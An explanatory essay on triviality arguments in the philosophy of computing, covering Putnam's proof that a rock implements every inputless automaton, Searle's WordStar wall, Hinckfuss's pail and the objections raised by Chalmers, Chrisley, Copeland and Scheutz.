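# Triviality arguments: does every physical system implement every computation?

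## What it means for a physical system to run a computation

Triviality arguments, in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of computing, start from the usual account of what it is for a physical object to run a computation and conclude that almost any object runs almost any computation. If these arguments are right, a rock, a wall or a pail of water runs the same programs as a laptop. If having a mind is a matter of running the right program, it also runs the same programs as a human brain. The two best-known versions come from the American philosophers Hilary Putnam, who published a proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, and John Searle, who argued soon afterwards that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Putnam was attacking a theory of mind that he had founded in the 1960s.

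The mathematical theory of computation dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined exactly what a step-by-step procedure can compute. The theory describes abstract objects such as the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A laptop is a physical object, but people also say that it runs a program. That statement is true only if the laptop and the abstract computation stand in a relation called implementation, which Putnam called realization. The mathematical theory does not define this relation, because theorems about abstract machines do not need it, and the triviality arguments all depend on how one defines it.

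### Two small machines

The simplest abstract machine that serves the purpose is the finite-state automaton (FSA), which has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. Some automata also produce an output at every step. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes each line of such a table as (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that in state S with input I, the machine moves to state S′ and outputs O′. In an inputless automaton, each state has one fixed successor.

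Putnam's example, here called the alternator, was an inputless automaton with two states, A and B, and the table A → B, B → A. Once started, it alternates between A and B forever.

A slightly richer machine, the parity machine, has two states, Even and Odd, and takes an input of 0 or 1 at each step:

| State now | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
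| Odd | 1 | Even |

A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If the machine starts in Even, its state shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

An automaton's trace is the sequence of states it passes through on one run. If the parity machine starts in Even and receives 1, 1, 0, 1, its trace is Even, Odd, Even, Even, Odd. It never receives a 0 while in Odd, so the trace doesn't depend on the third line of its table. A machine that differed only in moving from Odd to Even on a 0 would produce the same trace from the same inputs. The alternator is too small for this to happen, because it uses its whole table in two steps.

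### The simple mapping account

The simple mapping account is an early and very undemanding view of what it takes for a physical system to implement one of these machines. It holds that a physical system S implements a computation C if and only if (i) there is a mapping from physical states of S to the states of C, and (ii) the physical transitions mirror the computational ones, so that if C's table leads from s₁ to s₂, then whenever S is in a physical state that maps to s₁, it goes into a physical state that maps to s₂. If the automaton has inputs, the mapping also pairs them with physical events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the account to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Peter Godfrey-Smith coined the name in 2009.

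Take a push-button light switch, the sort where each press turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Divide time into steps of a second. A step with a press counts as input 1, a step without one as input 0. Map "lamp off" to Even and "lamp on" to Odd. The check is then a matter of going through the table. With the lamp off and no press, the lamp stays off, as the table requires of Even and 0. With the lamp off, a press turns it on: Even and 1 give Odd. With the lamp on and no press it stays on, and with the lamp on a press turns it off. All four lines match, so the switch implements the parity machine. (The opposite mapping, with "lamp on" as Even, passes the same check. The account requires only that some mapping works.)

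"Lamp off" already groups many physical conditions together. The switch has a continuum of possible conditions, since its spring can be a little warmer or its casing a little more worn, but the parity machine has only two states. The mapping therefore has to assign a great many physical conditions to the same formal state. Nobody objects to this for the switch, because all the conditions in the "off" group have an open circuit in common. But neither clause of the simple mapping account limits how conditions can be grouped.

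By the simple mapping account, a rock warming in the morning sun implements the alternator. The rock warms from temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to the alternator's state A, and T+1 and T+3 to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. Every state that maps to A is followed by one that maps to B, and vice versa, until the sequence ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a similar two-state machine. The physical state that maps to A, "at T or at T+2", is disjunctive, a list of conditions connected only by "or". One may object to this, or object that the sun caused the warming and that the rock would not have gone from T to T+1 in the evening. Both objections are reasonable, but they rely on requirements that the account as stated does not include.

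Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, names two attractions of the idea behind this loose account, that implementation is a structure-preserving mapping. He calls this idea the "Standard Position". First, it explains an obscure relation by a clear one that is also used in measurement theory and logic. Second, it makes implementation objective, because the mapping either exists or doesn't, whatever anybody thinks about the system or wants from it. If psychologists explained minds by the computations that brains run, and "running a computation" meant "looking to some observer as if it did", the explanation would presuppose the minds it was meant to explain. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, adds that the account is the natural default because it takes the mathematical theory as it stands, without further assumptions. He defends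 the account even though he accepts that it makes implementation trivial.

### From computations to minds

The parity machine can run on a light switch, on a coin that somebody turns over at every 1, or on a transistor circuit. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that the same computation can run on many kinds of hardware. In the 1960s Putnam argued that minds are like this too. A mollusc and a mammal may both be in pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain can hardly be identical with one particular kind of brain state. Automata suggested what pain might be instead. The state Odd is defined entirely by its place in the machine's table, where a 0 leaves the machine in Odd and a 1 sends it to Even, and it doesn't matter what Odd is made of. Perhaps a mental state, too, is whatever plays a certain part among stimuli, behaviour and other mental states.

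This suggestion combines two ideas that philosophers often conflate, as Piccinini complains in *The Mind as Neural Software?*. Functionalism is the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything else organised in an equivalent way. Computationalism is the view that this organisation is computational. One can accept either view and reject the other. Together they form computational functionalism, the view that a system's mental states depend only on which computation it implements, familiar from the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain.

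Chalmers identifies a claim that is enough to get the triviality arguments started. This claim, the thesis of computational sufficiency, holds that implementing a computation of the right kind is enough for having a mind. The thesis allows that some implemented computations yield no mind and that minds can arise in other ways. A stomach implements some computation as it digests food, but a computer could run the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. According to the thesis, thinking is different, because anything that ran the right computation would think. Chalmers takes the ambitions of artificial intelligence to rest on this thesis.

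With these pieces in place, the argument is short.

1. A physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match.
2. For nearly every physical system and nearly every computation, such a mapping exists.
3. For some computations, implementing one is enough for having a mind.

Therefore nearly every physical system has a mind. Indeed it has every mind that any computation is enough for.

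The second half of the conclusion is stranger than the first. Many panpsychists, who hold that mind is present throughout nature, would accept the first half, because they would grant a rock some faint experience. But if some computation is enough for the reader's mind, then the rock has that mind in full detail, along with everybody else's. The reader's brain is a physical system too, so, as Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, each of us should have all possible minds at once. This seems false even to somebody with no firm opinion about whether rocks have minds.

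Most philosophers therefore read the argument as a reductio, a proof that one of its premises is false, but disagree about which one. Putnam accepted the mappings and gave up computational functionalism. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, keeps the sufficiency premise and tightens the conditions on implementation. Schweizer accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever computation the brain does, but denies that this gives the bucket a mind. In his view, a computational science of the mind tacitly assumes sufficiency but doesn't need it.

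Philosophers disagree about how much dropping sufficiency would help. Sprevak points out that cognitive science also relies on a thesis of computational explanation, which holds that we have the particular cognitive processes we do because our brains implement particular computations. If brick walls implement those computations too, it is hard to see how the computations could explain what brains do and walls do not. Schweizer answers that explanation should begin with the capacities to be explained, such as language or planning. A bucket has none of these, so its computations have nothing to explain. This answer deals with the bucket, but it is less clear that it helps us choose between two rival computational theories of the same brain if the brain implements both.

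### How strong is the claim about mappings?

The premise that matching mappings exist nearly everywhere has several versions, some stronger than others, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating an argument for a weak version as if it established a strong one.

The strongest triviality claim is that every physical system implements every computation, or nearly every one. Philosophers call this unlimited pancomputationalism. Putnam's proof gives this result for automata without inputs, and Searle made a looser argument for it using the example of a wall. If it is true, claims about what a system computes are empty. Normally, someone who learns that a light switch implements the parity machine can predict what the next press will do. But if a doorstop also implements the parity machine, and the switch also implements every other two-state machine, the claim rules nothing out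 and gives no basis for the prediction.

A weaker version concerns only systems that already behave in the right way. Suppose that an automaton's inputs and outputs must be specific kinds of physical events, such as light on a retina or the movement of a hand. A rock has neither a retina nor a hand, so it is excluded. Putnam argued that any system that does produce the right outputs from the right inputs still implements every automaton with that pattern of behaviour. For example, let the parity machine announce its state at each step, and compare it with a machine that counts 1s in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3, and back to 0), announcing "even" at 0 and 2 and "odd" at 1 and 3. Both machines make the same announcements, although the first has two states and the second has four. If Putnam is right, a device that makes the right announcements runs both machines and infinitely many others, so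 there is no fact about which one it is running.

In this case, computational claims still imply something about a system's behaviour, but they imply nothing about what happens inside it, which is what they were meant to describe. As Shagrir explains, Putnam concluded that functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the doctrine that to be in a mental state is simply to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had thought their view was better than behaviourism because it could distinguish two creatures with the same behaviour but different mental lives.

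The mildest version, which is hard to deny, is that many systems implement several computations at once. The light switch implements the parity machine and also, if one maps all its conditions to a single state, the trivial one-state automaton. Chalmers notes that his desktop computer runs a text editor and a clock program at once, along with many sub-computations of each, and he sees no threat in this. On his view, implementation would be vacuous only if every system implemented every computation. A system can implement ten computations and no others, and which ten it implements is still an objective matter.

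Shagrir's example is more troublesome because neither of its two computations is part of the other. He describes an electrical gate with two input channels that emits between 5 and 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If anything above 5 volts counts as a 1 and the rest as 0, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the dividing line is 2.5 volts instead, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0. Both mappings use the same physical quantity, group neighbouring voltages together, and hold for every possible input, so neither lumps states together arbitrarily, as the rock's mapping did. Shagrir argues that by combining gates of this sort, an engineer could build one device that implements two different automata of equal complexity,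 however complex they are.

The claim that this gate computes AND is informative, because most objects don't compute AND, and anyone who knows that the gate does can predict its output once the dividing line is fixed. The difficulty arises only when we add computational sufficiency, because a single device could then implement two computations that are each enough for a mind, and so have two minds. Chalmers accepts that possibility and compares it to a future computer running two complex AI programs at once. Shagrir thinks it counts against sufficiency. The argument that one device could have two minds doesn't depend on Putnam's proof or on any claim about rocks, so it may still hold under a stricter definition of implementation that prevents a rock from implementing every computation.

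## Putnam's theorem about inputless automata

The rock warming in the morning sun implements the alternator only because its temperature climbs. A rock in a cellar stays at one temperature all day, so a mapping based on temperature gives it only one state. Putnam's theorem doesn't depend on a system happening to change temperature. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) quotes the theorem from Putnam's appendix: every "ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". The proof deals with automata that have no inputs or outputs.

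An open system stays in causal contact with its surroundings. Light falls on it, heat flows in and out, and other bodies pull on it by gravity. Sprevak remarks that almost every physical system of interest is open in this sense.

### Total states and two principles

The proof starts from the notion of a maximal state. A rock's maximal state is its complete and exact physical condition at one instant: where each atom is, how it is moving, and how strong the electromagnetic and gravitational fields are at every point inside the rock. The fields matter to the argument, and *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz 1998), which adapts Putnam's construction, describes physical states entirely as sets of field values within an object's boundary.

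Physicists represent each possible maximal state as a point in phase space, an abstract space with one dimension for every quantity that can vary. The rock occupies a single point at any instant and traces a path over time. While the rock sits in the cellar for a week with no visible change, its position in phase space keeps changing, because its atoms vibrate, a few of them decay, and passing traffic shakes the floor.

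Putnam adds two principles about physics, which Chrisley quotes in full in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*. The Principle of Continuity holds that the electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except perhaps at a finite or countably infinite number of points. A field may be discontinuous at a point particle, but it can't jump in strength along a whole surface. Putnam treats this principle as a physical law.

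The Principle of Noncyclical Behaviour holds that a system is in different maximal states at different times. Putnam's reason is that every ordinary open system receives signals from natural clocks, such as the moving bodies of the solar system and decaying radioactive atoms. These signals affect the rock's total state, and nothing can shield the rock from all of them, since nothing blocks gravity. Putnam thinks the principle is true of all ordinary macroscopic open systems, but he does not call it a law. It means that the rock's path through phase space never returns to a point it has left.

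### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam's example runs for seven minutes, with times t₁ to t₈ marking each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. The collection s₁ contains all the maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. The maximal states of the next minute form s₂, and so on up to s₇ for the last minute. Putnam calls these collections interval states. Since each minute includes its first instant but not its last, the rock is always in exactly one of them.

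To run the alternator for seven steps, the rock has to go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam defines two physical states:

- a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
- b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

He then maps a to A and b to B. The rock is in s₁, and therefore in a, from 12:00. At 12:01 it enters s₂, and therefore b. At 12:02 it enters s₃, and therefore a again. It keeps alternating between a and b until the run ends at 12:07, so according to the simple mapping account it has implemented the alternator.

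This step relies on the Principle of Noncyclical Behaviour. Suppose the rock were in exactly the same total state at 12:00:30 and at 12:01:30. That state would belong to both s₁ and s₂, and so to both a and b, and the mapping would put the rock in two formal states at once. As Chrisley explains, an automaton can't be in two states at once, so an ambiguous mapping like this doesn't count. The principle is a little stronger than the example requires, because a repeated total state makes the mapping ambiguous only if it occurs in minutes that map to different formal states. A total state from the first minute could recur in the third, since both minutes map to A.

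Putnam uses whole minutes rather than just the seven instants at which they begin because an automaton that goes from A to B must not pass through a third state on the way. The interval states cover every moment, so there is no gap in which the rock could be in some other state.

### The same recipe for another machine

The same trick works for machines less simple than the alternator. One such machine has three states, Start, Tick and Tock, and the table Start → Tick, Tick → Tock, Tock → Tick. It leaves Start after one step and never returns. If it begins in Start, its trace over seven steps is Start, Tick, Tock, Tick, Tock, Tick, Tock. The rock and its interval states stay the same, and only the way we group those states changes.

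| Time | Interval state | Alternator | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | A | Start |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | B | Tick |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | A | Tock |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | B | Tick |
| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | A | Tock |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | B | Tick |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | A | Tock |

Start corresponds to the physical state s₁, Tick to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and Tock to "s₃ or s₅ or s₇". The rock goes from Start to Tick at 12:01, from Tick to Tock at 12:02, 12:04 and 12:06, and from Tock back to Tick at 12:03 and 12:05. It is still in Tock when the run ends. These transitions match the table, so the rock has implemented both this machine and the alternator during the same seven minutes.

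The general proof follows the same steps. Write δ(q) for the state that follows q in an automaton's table, and let q₁ be the automaton's starting state. Its trace over n steps is q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, where each qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ). Divide the chosen stretch of time into n parts, with interval states s₁, …, sₙ. For each formal state q in the trace, let p(q) be the disjunction of all the sᵢ for which qᵢ = q, and map p(q) to q. Suppose the rock is in p(q) during part i. Since the interval states do not overlap, qᵢ must be q. In part i + 1 the rock is in sᵢ₊₁ and therefore in p(δ(q)), as the table requires. This holds for every part except the last, which has no successor within the run.

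The proof works however many states the automaton has. If its run has a billion steps, one divides the seven minutes into a billion parts. But the automaton must have no inputs, because otherwise its starting state wouldn't determine the whole trace. The recipe also includes no physical counterpart for any state that the trace doesn't reach. If the three-state machine begins in Tick, for example, it never enters Start, so Start has no counterpart. Chalmers bases one of his objections on this gap.

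Hemmo and Shenker use a similar example with eight physical states. Labelling these states alternately 1 and 0 gives the sequence 10101010, while labelling the first four 1 and the last four 0 gives 11110000 from the same physical evolution. They conclude that nothing in the system itself favours one labelling over the other. However, no inputless automaton with just two states has 11110000 as its trace, because state 1 would need two successors, itself and 0. The smallest inputless machine that displays this sequence has five states. Four display 1 in turn, and the fifth displays 0 and leads back to itself. By Putnam's recipe, the system implements that machine too, so their conclusion holds.

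### Fixed states and a finite interval

Some critics complain that a and b vary with time, so that the rock seems to alternate only because a is one condition at 12:00 and a different one at 12:02. Chalmers calls this a misreading. The set s₂ contains certain maximal states, and Putnam mentions the time only to specify which ones. Similarly, the passengers on this morning's 8:15 train are the same people in the evening, when none of them is on a train. In the unlikely event that the rock were in one of the s₂ conditions next Thursday, it would be in b then. The proof also supports Chalmers. As Chrisley notes, if a date were part of what defines a state, the interval states would differ by definition, and Putnam would not have needed an empirical principle about clocks.

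The theorem is that for any finite stretch of time and any inputless automaton, some mapping makes the rock run that automaton throughout that stretch. It doesn't follow that one mapping makes the rock run the alternator forever. By 12:08 the rock is in a total state that belongs to none of the seven interval states, so under Putnam's mapping it is in neither a nor b. Covering a longer stretch requires a new mapping, and anyone writing it down would have to know the rock's path in advance.

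Chrisley thinks this limit is important. Someone who has mapped a laptop's voltages to the states of its program can use the same mapping to predict what the machine will do tomorrow, whereas Putnam's mapping only relabels what has already happened. This is a real difference between rocks and laptops, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the simple mapping account doesn't require a mapping to be useful or to last for any particular length of time. The limit is also less reassuring than it looks, since a headache lasts only a finite time too. Bishop accepts the limit in *Dancing with Pixies*, claiming only that, over a finite window, every open system implements the trace of one particular automaton running a given program on a given input. He thinks this is enough to challenge the idea that a computer could be conscious simply because of the program it runs.

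### Could a rock repeat itself?

The proof requires that the rock never return to an earlier total state, and Chrisley doubts that Putnam has established this. A system midway between two clocks might receive complementary signals that cancel each other. Signals can also fade, or be distorted or blocked, and two different signals may affect a system in the same way. Chrisley also asks what physical law prevents a system from being a flip-flop, a device that receives identical pulses from a clock and switches back and forth between two states. With only two states, it could not run the three-state machine without an ambiguous mapping.

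Flip-flops in real circuits are not counterexamples, though, because Putnam's mapping starts from maximal states. A flip-flop has two stable voltages, but its maximal state also includes the motion of its atoms and the fields inside it. A counterexample would have to return exactly to an earlier condition in every atom and every field. Signals are also very unlikely to cancel exactly throughout a rock, if only because the Moon's pull on it keeps changing direction as the Earth turns. Chrisley is right that Putnam does not prove the principle for every open system, but exceptions seem likely to be very rare. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument. He notes that even if some systems did cycle because signals cancelled, it would still be a strong result that every noncyclic system implements every inputless automaton.

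Chrisley also worries that the Principle of Continuity seems to assume classical physics and so ignores the discreteness that quantum theory introduces. This matters little for the mapping, because the alternator's seven steps need only seven sets of states that do not overlap, and a rock has vastly more than seven distinguishable states even if their number is finite. A finite number would, however, limit how finely one can divide the rock's path, and so how many steps could be mapped onto seven minutes of it.

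The theorem does not cover closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings. Putnam could reply that no actual rock is closed, since nothing shields it from gravity. Imaginary closed systems still show why the theorem needs its premise. A sealed stone containing radioactive atoms is its own clock, as Putnam notes, and will not return to its earlier condition once an atom has decayed. However, an ideal pendulum swinging without friction in a vacuum might return to its starting condition every two seconds. If one divides its history into minutes, every minute contains the same total states, so the interval states coincide and the recipe fails.

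Part of the result still holds if time is divided more finely. If each two-second cycle is divided into halves, the pendulum implements the alternator, and if each cycle is divided into thirds, it implements a machine that cycles through three states. But it can't implement the machine with Start, Tick and Tock for longer than two seconds, because that machine never returns to Start, whereas the pendulum returns to the condition mapped to Start. A closed object in which nothing changes implements only a machine that stays in one state.

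### Does state a cause state b?

So far the argument has shown only that the rock's sequence of states matches the automaton's. Putnam also claims that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b, and that being in b causes it to go into a. Without this claim, a critic could grant all the mappings and reply that only those with causal transitions count as implementations.

To defend it, Putnam imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows the laws of nature. This being learns that the rock was in state a at some moment t, and what the conditions at the rock's surface were at t. It can't work out t from the state alone, because a covers four separate minutes. According to Putnam, it can work out t from the surface conditions, because signals from natural clocks leave traces both on the rock's surface and inside it.

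He asks us to think of these traces as images of a clock face. Suppose the image on the surface showed the hand at 12 while the image an arbitrarily small distance beneath it showed the hand at 11. The fields would jump along the entire surface, which would violate the Principle of Continuity. So the surface conditions at t fit only one of the interior conditions that a allows, and the omniscient being can work out the rock's maximal state. The being can use this state, the laws of nature and the surface conditions from then on to calculate everything the rock does next, and so predict that it will be in b during the following minute.

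Chrisley's doubts about clocks also apply to the step from surface to interior. If the signals at two different times left the same image on the surface, the surface at one time could fit the interior at the other, and the omniscient being could not tell which time it was.

Even if the calculation works, one may doubt that it establishes a causal connection. Putnam says he is using the notion of causation usual in mathematical physics, which requires only that one event can be derived from another, given the laws and the boundary conditions (the influences that reach the system from outside). He admits that this notion is in some respects less reasonable than the everyday one. In his example, a man drops a stone on a glass, and his face twitches at the same moment. If in every possible course of events the drop and the twitch occur together or not at all, someone who knows about the twitch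 can predict that the glass will break, and the formalism doesn't distinguish the twitch from the drop.

Chrisley replies that a notion of causation that doesn't distinguish the twitch from the drop is hardly a notion of causation at all. Putnam argues that the alternative is worse, because it explains causes by what would have happened in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and both possible worlds and similarity are vaguer than the notion of computation they would help to explain. Chrisley points out that Putnam's own account refers to a system's possible trajectories, so he can't object to possibilities as such. In Chrisley's view, Putnam has shown at most that anyone who finds causation everywhere will also find computation everywhere.

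Chalmers argues that the proof has a fault even if one accepts derivation as the test of causation. The omniscient being uses "the boundary conditions at subsequent times", which include everything that acts on the rock from outside during the minute when it is supposed to be in b. Chalmers argues that the derivation may not use this information. If a causes b, then the rock's condition during the first minute, together with the laws and perhaps the boundary conditions during that minute, should determine that it is in b during the second. Once the derivation also specifies every outside influence throughout the second minute, no unspecified influence can disturb the rock, so it is no surprise that the outcome is fixed. Chalmers compares this to observing that fixing the rock's physical state during the next minute fixes its physical state during the next minute.

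Suppose a lorry drove past at 12:01 and shook the cellar floor. The state b contains only total states that the rock actually passed through, so the total states in s₂ are those of a rock shaken by that lorry. If the lorry had taken another street, the atoms would have moved differently, and the rock would have left the path that defines s₂. It could have been in a throughout the first minute and then in neither a nor b for most of the second minute.

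One could try to save the claim by counting the rock as in b for a whole minute if it is in b when the minute begins. Chalmers answers that the same rule would then have to apply to a. A disturbance just after 12:00 could push the rock off its path, so that it counted as in a for that minute but was never in b during the next.

In Putnam's defence, physicists legitimately use later boundary conditions. To calculate how a metal rod cools, for example, they need to know the temperature at its ends throughout the cooling. But they are calculating what the rod does in one particular environment. When we say that a machine's being in A makes it go to B, we mean that it would do so in other environments too, at least in ordinary ones. Putnam's derivation gives no reason to believe this about the rock. His proof also relies on the rock's openness to outside influences to ensure that it never repeats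 a state, and the same openness makes its next state depend on more than its present one. A closed system that obeys deterministic laws would escape this objection, because its present state alone determines the next, but nothing guarantees that it never repeats a state.

Scheutz thinks that objections such as Chalmers's leave the core of Putnam's construction intact, since one can always find a correspondence by choosing the physical states cleverly. Such a mapping does always exist, and the simple mapping account requires nothing more for implementation. The boundary-condition objection matters to those who think, as Putnam did, that implementation requires causal transitions.

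Chalmers concedes that the defect is easy to repair in any system that contains a reliable clock, meaning a part that runs through a sequence of states whatever its surroundings do. Bishop does this by replacing the rock with a counting machine and mapping counts c₁, c₃ and c₅ to A and c₂, c₄ and c₆ to B. Each count forces the next, so being in A causes the machine to go into B regardless of later boundary conditions. The theorem then no longer covers every open system, only those that contain something that works like a counter. Chalmers suspects that most physical systems contain one, perhaps in patterns of radioactive decay.

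## Searle's wall and Hinckfuss's pail

In 1978, ten years before Putnam published his proof, the Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised a similar problem without a proof. The American philosopher William Lycan had presented an early version of a paper on functionalism to the Australasian Association of Philosophy, and in the discussion Hinckfuss asked the audience to consider a pail of water standing in the sun. Sunlight stirs up currents in the water, and its molecules collide constantly. Some of this activity might match the functional organisation of a human being, at least for a while. A functionalist would then seem bound to say that the water has a human mind for that time. Lycan included the example in the version of the paper he published in 1981.

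Lycan took the pail to be a case of chance, in which the water might happen to fall into the right organisation, as a shuffled pack of cards might come out in order. Suppose we decide in advance to count a certain cubic millimetre of water as in state A when it is warmer than average and in state B when it is cooler, and we check it once a second. If warm and cool are equally likely at every check, the odds that it runs the alternator for twenty steps, starting in A, are 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A ten-litre pail contains ten million cubic millimetres, so we should expect about ten of them to do it. With Putnam's recipe, we choose the mapping afterwards, so every cubic millimetre runs the alternator.

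Under a mapping fixed in advance, water is extremely unlikely to fall into the organisation of a whole human brain, even for a second. A functionalist can accept that if this ever happened, the water would briefly have a mind. The other reading, on which the water has a mind all the time, is much harder to accept.

### WordStar in the wall

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) is the published text of his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. In it he asks what sort of fact about a brain could make it a computer. He begins with Turing's definition of a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s. A home computer contains no literal 0s or 1s, but engineers treat one voltage as a 0 and another as a 1. Philosophers have imagined doing the same with cats, mice and cheese, or with pigeons trained to peck.

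Most functionalists welcomed this variety, since a carburettor can also be brass or steel. Searle replies that we define carburettors by a physical effect, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. But we define computers by assigning them 0s and 1s, and he thinks people can assign these to anything. He concludes that the wall behind him was running WordStar, because it contained "some pattern of molecule movements which is isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar". (Two things are isomorphic if they have the same structure.) He adds that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

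In 1990 Searle claimed that for any program, *some* sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. That claim is harmless, since an ordinary computer running WordStar makes it true of WordStar. The wall example requires the stronger claim that *any* sufficiently complex object implements the program under some description. Searle made this stronger claim in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of Mind*, in a passage that Scheutz quotes.

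Searle did not show that the pattern exists. Sprevak notes that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, but says one might reasonably ask Searle to show that it exists.

With a simple code fixed in advance, even a wall of 10²⁵ atoms is unlikely to match a long computation. Suppose an atom to the left of its average position stands for 0, an atom to the right stands for 1, and these positions vary like coin tosses. For each bit in the computer's memory, the wall then needs an atom whose history matches that bit's history. Over eighty steps a bit has 2⁸⁰ possible histories, or about 10²⁴, so at least one of the wall's atoms will very probably match any history we choose. Over two hundred steps there are about 10⁶⁰ histories, and we should no longer expect a match. Each further step doubles the number of atoms needed, and a personal computer of 1990 ran two hundred steps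 in a small fraction of a second. With this kind of code, Searle's wall is therefore in the same position as Lycan's pail.

We can guarantee a match over a longer run by grouping the wall's total states into disjunctive states after the run, as Putnam did with the rock. But defending Searle this way shows only that the wall's states match one run of the program.

Chalmers thinks this falls far short of implementing WordStar, because each state must also lead reliably to the right successor, a requirement he expresses with strong conditionals. He estimates the difficulty for an automaton whose state has 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, which gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Each state imposes its own constraint, and he puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets all the constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The probability that the wall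 implements the automaton could be higher, because Searle may search through a vast number of mappings and needs only one that works.

Chalmers admits that nobody can conclusively rule out such a mapping while the fundamental constituents of matter remain unknown, because every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. He thinks that anyone who relies on this possibility needs a very strong argument for it, and Searle gives none.

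### Copeland's labels

The philosopher Jack Copeland turned Searle's wall example into a theorem in *What is computation?* (Copeland, 1996). As Scheutz explains, Copeland starts with a formal specification of a computer's architecture and of an algorithm that runs on it. A labelling scheme selects parts of an object and specifies which label each part has at any given time. An object computes a function if, under some labelling, it satisfies a specification of a machine that computes that function. Copeland uses the name "Searle's theorem" for the result that any object with enough distinguishable parts satisfies any such specification under some labelling.

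The proof works by labelling the wall. We run WordStar on a real computer for a number of steps and record what each register, a small storage cell in the processor, contains at each step. We then assign a part of the wall to each register. During the first interval of time, we label each part with what its register contained at the first step, during the second interval with what it contained at the second step, and so on. The labels on the wall then change exactly as the computer's registers did.

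Copeland finds three faults in this labelling. The real computer did all the computing, and somebody copied the results onto the wall afterwards. The labelling covers only the recorded run. It also does not support claims about what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed a different key. Copeland therefore accepts only what he calls honest models, in which the labelling was not constructed after the fact and the right claims about what the machine would have done in other circumstances are true.

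The first condition needs some care because a labelling, if it is an abstract mapping, existed before anybody wrote it down, just as the digits of π existed before anybody calculated them. Its date of discovery seems irrelevant to what the wall was doing. If the date did matter, whether the wall computes would depend on the history of the people who label it, which is close to what Searle believes. Labelling after the fact is better read as a symptom of another problem. Nothing in the wall fixes what the next label should be, so one needs the record of the run to assign the labels. The requirement about other circumstances addresses this problem directly.

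Scheutz argues that walls can be honest models of finite-state automata, including automata with inputs. He locates the inputs at the object's surface and the states in its interior. He divides the run into intervals and pairs the condition of the surface in each interval with the automaton's input at that step. He then pairs the condition of the interior in the next interval with the state that the automaton's transition table requires. The rule covers every possible input sequence in advance, so Scheutz denies that he constructs the labelling after the fact.

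For the parity machine, this means that the condition of a rock's surface at noon counts as a 1 or a 0 according to the next item on the input list. Scheutz admits that there is no systematic relation between inputs and surface conditions. To find out whether the rock is in Even or Odd, one has to read the list and work out the parity oneself. Copeland found the same fault in the WordStar wall, where all the computing took place outside the wall.

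Scheutz's answer to the second condition is also weak. He says his labelling meets it vacuously because it is defined only for one particular input string, so the question of what the object would have done with other inputs has no meaning apart from the labelling. He adds that a real computer also fails in some circumstances, such as in a strong magnetic field. But in ordinary conditions a laptop responds correctly to an enormous range of inputs under a single labelling. Scheutz does not conclude that the theorem threatens computational theories of mind. He thinks his example shows that Copeland's two conditions are insufficient and that philosophers still need a better theory of implementation.

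### Syntax and the observer

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block universal realizability, his name for the result that everything implements every program. He mentioned unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali that emphasised causal relations among program states and people's ability to program and control the mechanism. But he argued that a tighter definition would not solve what he considered the deeper problem, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. An object has mass whatever anybody thinks about it, but in Searle's view a voltage is a 0 only because somebody treats it as one.

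Searle compares computers with chairs. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it does not function as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, Searle grants that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain isomorphic to a run of vi, the text editor on his computer. He denies that his brain would therefore be running vi, because computation also requires an agent who gives the pattern a computational interpretation.

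This is why blocking universal realizability does not refute the second claim. Suppose philosophers agreed on conditions so strict that only one object in the universe had the structure of vi. Most walls would then implement nothing of interest, and universal realizability would be false. According to Searle, the one remaining object would still not be computing until somebody treated it as computing. The second claim would, however, get no support from the first, and would rest mainly on the comparison with chairs.

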